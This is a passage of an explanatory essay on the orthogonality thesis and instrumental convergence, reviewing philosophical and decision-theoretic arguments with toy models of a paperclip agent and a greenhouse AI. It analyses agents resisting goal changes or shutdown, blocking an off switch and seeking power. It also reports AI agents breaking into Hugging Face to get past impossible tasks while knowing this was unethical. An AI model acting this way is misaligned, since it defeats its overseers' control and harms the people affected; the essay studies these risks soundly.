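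The paperclip agent can escape both arguments. A farmer can want rain without thinking that the clouds have a duty to provide it. Likewise, the agent can want people not to switch it off, for the sake of paperclips, without claiming a right to its freedom. It then has made no claim that it must extend to the patients. It can also value itself only as useful equipment. Petersen reports that the philosopher Allan Gibbard made a related objection to Korsgaard, that the Roman emperor Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible and be thoroughly coherent.

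Korsgaard could answer that the paperclip agent has not reflected properly, because it never found out why paperclips should give it a reason to act. That may well be a failure of rationality in her sense, but the agent could still design a better furnace.

### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Michael Smith proposed a different link between reason and goals in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, something is desirable only if all fully rational agents would want it. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that a fully rational agent, in this sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options vividly, not being depressed or apathetic, and trying to make one's desires fit together. None of these conditions mentions a particular goal, so it would be a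 remarkable discovery if every agent that met them ended up wanting the same things.

Smith thought reasons require this convergence because a desire that someone merely happens to have is arbitrary, and an arbitrary desire cannot justify anything. The paperclip agent wants paperclips only because of how someone made it. But Sobel thinks arbitrary desires can provide reasons. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, even if a fully rational agent could prefer vanilla.

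Smith's theory allows for different tastes, because rational agents could all agree that people who prefer beer should drink beer and people who prefer wine should drink wine. This allowance doesn't cover an agent that wants paperclips, because its goal is an ideal rather than a taste, a distinction Sobel takes from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Similarly, the paperclip agent would resist an engineer who planned to make it love staples, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Smith's theory requires fully rational agents to share their ideals, so either this agent would give up paperclips or all the others would adopt its goal.

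Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replied that much of this agreement came from force, religious authority, or a moral vocabulary that people already shared. Smith would need historical cases in which facts and logic produced agreement between people who began with radically different desires. The paperclip agent's initial desires are much further from ours than those of any human culture, and a single holdout would defeat the theory. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes this point about unanimity while defending Gilbert Harman's objection about successful criminals.

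In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls the route taken in the 1994 book a "dead end". Smith imagines two excellent philosophers who carefully consider each other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, and the other a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, we would already need to know what is desirable.

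Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Just as a parasite can be good or bad at living off its host, an agent can be good or bad at knowing the world and satisfying its desires. The paperclip agent seems to do very well by this standard. Smith has argued elsewhere that an ideal agent would also want not to interfere with other agents' use of these abilities. That desire would protect the patients, but Gibbard's Caligula would reject this step in the argument.

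### Two meanings of intelligence

A further objection is that the orthogonality thesis is true only of a narrow kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

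According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only the ability to find means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that plays Go at a superhuman level is like the soldier, and it threatens no one because its reasoning is limited to the game.

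To become dangerous, the Go program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to as well. A defender of the argument could say that no goal is really better than another, or that the machine might see what is right without being moved by it. Müller and Cannon reply that either claim would itself need to be defended.

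In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would rarely change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would almost always keep the goal it already has.

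There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip agent to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the agent refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the agent obeys, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The agent changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", it would correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they don't know what they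 want, and that this is a sign of confusion more than of intelligence.

A machine can have general intelligence, including the ability to reason about ethics, and use all of it to make paperclips. This answers the charge that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence. Müller and Cannon's evidence from human reflection is also weaker than it looks, because people have many desires and can judge one by another, as Hume's explanation suggests. However, Häggström assumes that the agent has no standard except its own goal, and admits that the argument becomes somewhat circular if objective moral truths could provide another.

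### From moral truths to a moral machine

Suppose it is objectively true that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. For this truth to protect the patients, Häggström argues, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. The philosophers who believe in moral truths of this kind mostly make their promises about *rational* agents, so a further premise is needed: that a highly intelligent machine would be rational in the sense they have in mind. The main views differ on these premises:

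| View | Are there moral truths for every rational agent? | Would a capable machine find them? | Would they move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | No, reason alone gives no one a goal | Does not arise | Only if it already had a suitable desire |
| Korsgaard | Yes, acting for reasons commits one to them | If it reflects fully on its reasons | If it is consistent |
| Parfit | Yes, whatever the agent wants | If it responds correctly to reasons | If it is rational, but not automatically |
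| Smith | Yes, if all fully rational agents would share the relevant desires | If its beliefs and desires can withstand criticism | If it is rational |

Bostrom allows that there could be moral truths, and even that they could motivate everyone who fully understands them. A machine could still be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack the ability to understand those truths. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, objects that moral truths of this kind would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. The objection would be right if a machine had to understand those truths to be highly intelligent.

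It is hard to name a task that would require an agent to share people's moral beliefs rather than just know them. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would have to predict and persuade people, so it would learn in great detail what they consider wrong. It could learn this without agreeing, just as an anthropologist can know every food taboo of a culture and still eat the food. That knowledge would be enough to write a moving speech about the sanctity of life, or to work out when a hospital's guards would object to the agent's actions.

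Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can recognise a moral objection and act against it. During the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents recognised that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway. This shows that the ability to give the correct moral verdict does not guarantee good behaviour. It doesn't refute the idea that moral knowledge motivates, because the agents might only have repeated what people say about hacking without understanding why it is wrong.

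Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not spare humanity. Häggström describes a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2014. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent machine might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of it. Häggström doubts that all the premises about moral truth hold, and thinks the chance that they do lowers the risk from AI but does not eliminate it.

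### A goal that needs working out

Petersen's argument that reasoning could lead to ethics starts from the difficulty of defining a paperclip, rather than from moral truths. It is unclear whether staples count, or a clip only 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap in use, or one that could never clip anything because no paper or people remain. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the agent would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

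If Hume is right, it seems impossible for an agent to learn what it really wants. To learn that one version of a goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Without a standard, it would be switching goals rather than learning. Yet people do seem to learn what they really want. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value good cheer more than money and is better for it. Petersen proposes that the standard is coherence. An agent can adjust its beliefs and its vague aims until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. For example, if it wants clips that can hold paper and learns that tiny ones can't, it will stop counting them toward its goal.

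Petersen argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp distinction between a future self and a descendant, so it should treat its descendants' goals as continuous with its own. It should also consider the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. If they built it to make paperclips, they wanted the paperclips for holding paper, so it would aim to make useful ones and leave the people who use them alive. If the designer was a mad scientist with a grudge, the agent would see that the scientist's goals were connected with those of other people. It would then look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

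The step from understanding other people's goals to adopting them is the weakest. Evolution shaped human desires in ways that led people to reproduce, but people who understand this still use contraception without being incoherent. The paperclip agent could study its designers' intentions to learn what "paperclip" meant and still have no wish to help them. Petersen takes the idea of continuity between copies from Bostrom, but Bostrom suggests grouping such copies by the goals they share. The patients want to live and have no interest in maximising paperclips, so they would be outside the agent's group.

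Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be highly ethical, because the argument has many steps that must all hold. For comparison, six steps that were each 82% likely to hold, given the earlier ones, would all hold about 30% of the time. Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the agent would have nothing to work out and "we would still be in serious trouble". Four years later, *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) still listed how a machine could learn its final values among the unsolved problems.

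Unlike the paperclip agent, present-day language models are not given one precisely defined goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. These values help them pick out what is relevant. Without such values, an intelligence would face too many possibilities to consider, and no computer could calculate a realistic utility function over all of them.

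Heylighen may be right that a machine needs some sense of what matters to think efficiently. But what matters depends on the task, and a burglar also has to know which facts about a house are relevant. Human writing contains cruelty and greed as well as kindness, and after models learn from it, developers train them further. If a language model spares the hospital, it probably does so because of the text it learned from and its later training, not because reason requires it.

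## What would a machine's rationality tell us about what it will do?

Reason alone does not determine a machine's final goals, but a rational machine might still be predictable. Perhaps machines with very different goals would all want resources and resist shutdown, just as people with very different ambitions nearly all want money. That depends mostly on what the machines' goals are about and what else they could do. Knowing that a machine is rational rules out no behaviour unless we also assume something about its goals.

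### Every behaviour maximises something

Suppose we knew that a machine would always act as if it were maximising expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that we would still know nothing about what it would do. Take whatever the machine would do in every possible situation, and define its utility function like this:

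U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the machine would do *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

For any machine, we can define a utility function that looks at the machine's history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and gives the highest possible utility to whatever the machine does next. A program that plays brilliant chess, a program that gives away its queen and a stone lying in a field all maximise a function of this kind.

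Bales makes the same point about circular trades. The academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract may not have cyclic preferences. Perhaps the academic most wanted the assistant professorship at the first step, the associate professorship at the second and the full professorship at the third. Those would be three different outcomes, so the preferences would contain no cycle. Money-pump arguments therefore assume that the agent doesn't care about certain details, such as the step at which it holds each contract.

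Unusual beliefs can also explain any behaviour. If a machine throws its wire into the sea, we can say that it wants paperclips and believes the sea turns wire into paperclips. Bales concludes that expected utility theory makes predictions only if we limit both the utilities and the credences a machine might have. This seriously weakens the theory's original appeal, which was that it seemed to require almost no knowledge of the machine.

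Shah argued against the idea that coherence makes an agent goal-directed, meaning that it consistently acts to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) took the opposite side in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The case for a force towards goal-directed behaviour is good when an agent already cares about outcomes, because going in circles then wastes things it wants. Training would also tend to change a system that liked going in circles, because developers usually reward results and the system would score badly, but no theorem about coherence implies this.

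### Goals about where things end up

We can conclude much more from the theory if we assume that only the final result matters to the agent. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove this for a simple world without chance, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state at each step. The agent values only the state at the end.

A hypothetical robot in a house with a kitchen, a study and a bedroom can move from any room to any other at each step, but it always stays where it is. If staying is the best policy, the kitchen must be at least as good as the study, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could have ended up in the study. The study must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays in the study when it starts there. The same reasoning applies to the bedroom, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if it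 doesn't care which of the three rooms it ends up in.

The theorem generalises this example. An agent reveals an inconsistent preference if it sometimes chooses a route to X over a route to Y and sometimes does the opposite. Some set of unequal values will explain the agent's behaviour unless such inconsistencies link all the final states, directly or through a chain. In that case, the only explanation is that the agent values every final state equally. The proof doesn't rely on trades or on anyone trying to take the agent's money. It also extends to nearly optimal agents, for which an inconsistency between two states shows that the agent values them *almost* equally.

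The theorem depends on the assumption that only final states bring rewards. If the robot can also get rewards along the way, we can say that it enjoys standing still, and its behaviour is optimal again. The theorem also rules nothing out if every route leads to a different final state. For example, if the robot keeps a perfect diary and the diary counts as part of the final state, we can explain anything it does by saying that it wanted that diary. Real actions leave traces, so to apply the theorem to a real machine, we have to judge which traces could matter to it. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in, as every real agent is.

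### Means to almost any end

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it serves another goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, make paperclips or count grains of sand can do more of it if it keeps running and acquires more computers. Bostrom adds that such an agent might see people as a threat to its plans, and that people's bodies and belongings are also resources.

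The argument is meant to work even if we know nothing about the agent's final goals, so it depends on the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence came with good goals, the agent's interest in computers would be much less worrying.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. One reply is that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent would rather avoid, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed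 to do without.

### Random desires in a greenhouse

To test the thesis, Gallow treats an agent's desires as random and asks which choices are likely to be rational. Gallow assumes that we expect the agent to value every possible world equally, that its desire for each world is as likely to be above that expected value as below it by any given amount, and that we can infer nothing about its desire for one world from its desire for another.

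In a single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as acquiring resources or leaving them alone. With three or more options, however, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one option guarantees one outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If desires follow a normal distribution, the guaranteed outcome is best for 36.6% of random agents and each coin toss for 31.7%. A coin toss averages two random values, so it is less often extremely good or bad. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining technology or killing people would generally leave less to chance, and points out that people's response to an attack would be hard to predict.

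Decisions with several steps produce a stronger bias. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse. It can plant tomatoes today, or wait until tomorrow and then choose between tomatoes, beans, cucumbers and peppers. On Gallow's assumptions, the AI might care about the day as well as the crop, so there are five possible results. If its desire for each follows the same distribution, only 20% of random agents will most want tomatoes today, and the other 80% will wait.

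This shows that the result about single decisions is limited. Given any two complete plans for the greenhouse, each is equally likely to be better than the other, but four of the five plans begin with waiting. Similarly, the best plans for most goals might begin with acquiring resources, even if no plan is more likely than any other to be best.

However, an agent biased towards having more choices need not be biased towards staying alive. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. This result assumes that the agent can care separately about each route through the game. An agent that cared only about whether it was alive at the end, and preferred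 to survive, would take the safe option.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that cares only about final outcomes and maximises expected utility in a decision tree with a limited number of steps. Its utility function is random, with three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to get a particular utility, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others. The utilities need not be independent, which is an advantage because real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly.

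In this model, an agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option allows everything that another allows and something more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. In the greenhouse, waiting keeps tomatoes available and adds three other crops. If the agent cares only about the crop, and the utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it prefers one of the new crops 75% of the time. The other 25% of the time, it prefers tomatoes and doesn't care when it plants them. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it waits 87.5% of the time overall.

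Waiting may also be dangerous. Suppose that frost might kill the plants overnight, and that the agent gives an empty greenhouse a utility of 0. Returning to the version with five separate results, the best of tomorrow's four has an average utility of 0.8. The chance that the agent waits is then 0.8 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of frost:

| What the agent values | Risk of frost | Chance that it waits |
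|---|---|---|
| Only the crop | 0 | 87.5% |
| The crop and the day | 0 | 80% |
| The crop and the day | 25% | 60% |
| The crop and the day | 50% | 40% |

A tendency that is strong when an agent loses nothing by waiting can disappear when waiting is risky. Tarsney thinks it would be most useful to calculate how often an agent would seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and had a lot to lose by failing. That requires well-supported assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it faces, which nobody yet has for advanced machines.

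### When power has no single measure

Tarsney's model lends some support to the argument for instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died, so survival offers at least as much power as death. Free information has a similar advantage, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney also proves that if an option extends an agent's range of possibilities in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to meeting this condition, although Tarsney admits that this would take some idealisation.

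But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose the greenhouse AI must order seeds from one of two suppliers. Supplier X lets it rule out one of four crops and sends one of the other three at random. Supplier Y lets it name a favourite, which arrives with probability 1/2, while each of the other three crops arrives with probability 1/6.

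| Agent | Expected utility with X | Expected utility with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one crop is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one crop is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses X because it wants the power to avoid the one bad crop, while an agent that is hard to please chooses Y because it wants the best chance of the one good crop. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of every situation by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. To predict that, we would first have to know what kind of utility function the agent is likely to have.

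This problem matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the best position an agent that maximises expected utility can be in. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects an excellent result without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. If a future machine lived among many powerful rivals, as people and countries do, we could predict much less about its behaviour from instrumental convergence.

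An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Even then, an agent might not destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that countries seek power without wiping out every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere.

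### More resources than what?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues against the idea that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. An action seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would. Sharadin always names the alternative, so that one action promotes a goal *rather than* another action, because comparing every action with doing nothing fails in some cases. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, because the employer rejects anyone who follows up. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't be better than itself.

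This makes a large difference to Bostrom's argument. Compared with acquiring no resources, acquiring extreme amounts promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no option in between. Sharadin compares it to the claim that, almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by eating people than by eating poison. That is true, but it is a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

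Sharadin thinks the more worrying claim, that extreme amounts of resources promote almost any goal better than moderate amounts do, is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Sharadin argues that the claim also fails on another account, which says that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely.

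A defender of Bostrom could reply that spare resources can always remove some small risk. With a million dollars, the buyer could pay someone to open the shop if it were closed. But making a million dollars first would take years, and the buyer wants the gum now. The reply works better for a goal with no deadline, and Sharadin's objection is weak when a goal has no upper limit. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use another tonne of steel. The examples show that Bostrom's argument is too general when it covers almost all goals, but it may still be right about the goals that some machines will have.

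### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Gallow's model gives more support to keeping one's final goals than to anything else on Bostrom's list. The usual argument is that an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals, so the paperclip agent would resist an engineer who planned to make it value staples.

Suppose the greenhouse AI will choose between beans and peppers tomorrow, and a software update would make it choose beans. If its desires are random and concern only the crop, there is a 50% chance that it prefers peppers and will refuse the update. If it prefers beans, it is indifferent to the update, and if it then decides by coin toss, its overall chance of keeping its present desires is 75%. If it also cares about the update itself, there are three possible outcomes: beans with its old desires, peppers with its old desires, and beans with new desires. If its desires for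 these outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, the update leads to the best outcome a third of the time, so the AI will refuse it two-thirds of the time.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. If a machine gives up the goal of making paperclips, from then on it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. Likewise, someone who loses interest in a concert and stops saving for the ticket is not being irrational.

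The objection works for goals that fade away, but it is less convincing when an agent deliberately changes its goal. At 11:59, the paperclip agent still wants paperclips, and it can press a button that would make it want staples instead. If its goal covers all the paperclips that will ever exist, pressing the button is a bad means to a goal it has at that moment. The same follows from expected utility theory, in which an agent uses its present utilities to evaluate each option, including what it would do later if its utilities changed. If the agent instead cared only about the paperclips it made while it still wanted them, the timing objection would be much stronger.

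James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that even an agent that cares about all future paperclips could gain by changing its utility function in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. Suppose a steel mill offers the agent enough wire for 100 paperclips if it will give the mill 30 of them afterwards. Once the wire has arrived, the agent has no reason to hand over the 30. If the mill can read the agent's code, it will foresee this and refuse the deal. But if the agent first rewrites itself to care more about keeping this promise than about 30 paperclips, the mill will deliver the wire, and the agent will end up with 70 more paperclips than it would have had without the deal.

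This works only if others can see the agent's goals and treat it differently because of them. The agent might also be able to bind itself in another way, such as by giving the payment to a third party in advance. So goal preservation is a reasonable default for an agent with long-term goals, but bargaining can reverse it, and so can a threat like the one in Häggström's example of a heap of 10^17 paperclips.

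### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Tarsney's results apply only to agents that maximise expected utility, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that every capable agent must do so. Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid sure losses. If so, such an agent may lack the usual reason to resist shutdown.

Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts running until it is shut down. Suppose the operators of an agent that makes paperclips might switch it off at noon or leave it running until evening. If trained this way, the agent would prefer 10 paperclips by noon to 9 by noon, and 30 by evening to 29 by evening. But it would have no preference between 10 by noon and 30 by evening, just as someone might have no preference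 between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

Now suppose the agent has a 50% chance of shutdown at noon. By spending the time it takes to make one paperclip, it can block the off switch and reduce that chance to 10%. An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would compare these totals:

- leaving the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20
- blocking the switch: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27

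It would block the switch. Thornley's agent would leave the switch alone because it compares the options separately for each length of time before shutdown. Blocking leaves it with 9 paperclips instead of 10 if shutdown comes at noon, and 29 instead of 30 if shutdown comes in the evening. A lack of preference between lengths is not enough to justify this choice. The agent also needs the principle that it should not choose an option that is worse for every possible length.

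An agent that was indifferent between 10 paperclips by noon and 30 by evening would prefer 11 by noon to 30 by evening, so it would have a reason to get its operators to switch it off early whenever that gained it one paperclip. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would not have that reason.

Thornley's proposal removes one worrying instrumental goal, staying on, but leaves others in place. If stealing wire would give the agent more paperclips both by noon and by evening, it would still have a reason to steal. And if the fastest way to make paperclips happened to disable the off switch, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. The proposal also depends on whether developers can train such preferences into a very capable system and keep them there. If they can, a machine could be competent and hard to exploit without trying to stay on.

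### What else has to be known

To predict what a particular machine will do, we need to know what goals training has given it. Bales suggests studying the systems that current methods produce, on the assumption that AGI will come from similar methods. Alternatively, successful agents may tend to have fairly simple goals, because these take less computation. Neither approach is easy. Language models can rank outcomes quite consistently without working harder for the ones they rank highly, so a machine's stated preferences may not reveal the goals behind its behaviour. Training might also give a machine an aversion to seeking power, which could lead it to refuse power that would help it achieve its other goals.

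We also need to know how far ahead its goals reach. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. Bales describes an agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on where, when or how many. That agent always has another game to win, so more computers and a longer life would remain useful to it. The two agents could be equally rational and equally good at planning.

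Finally, an agent can choose only from the options it has. Nobody could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face just from knowing that they were rational. Someone who also knew about the impossible tasks and the gaps in the isolation might have guessed that the agents would look for another way to pass. If the tasks had been possible, honest work might have been easier than breaking in.
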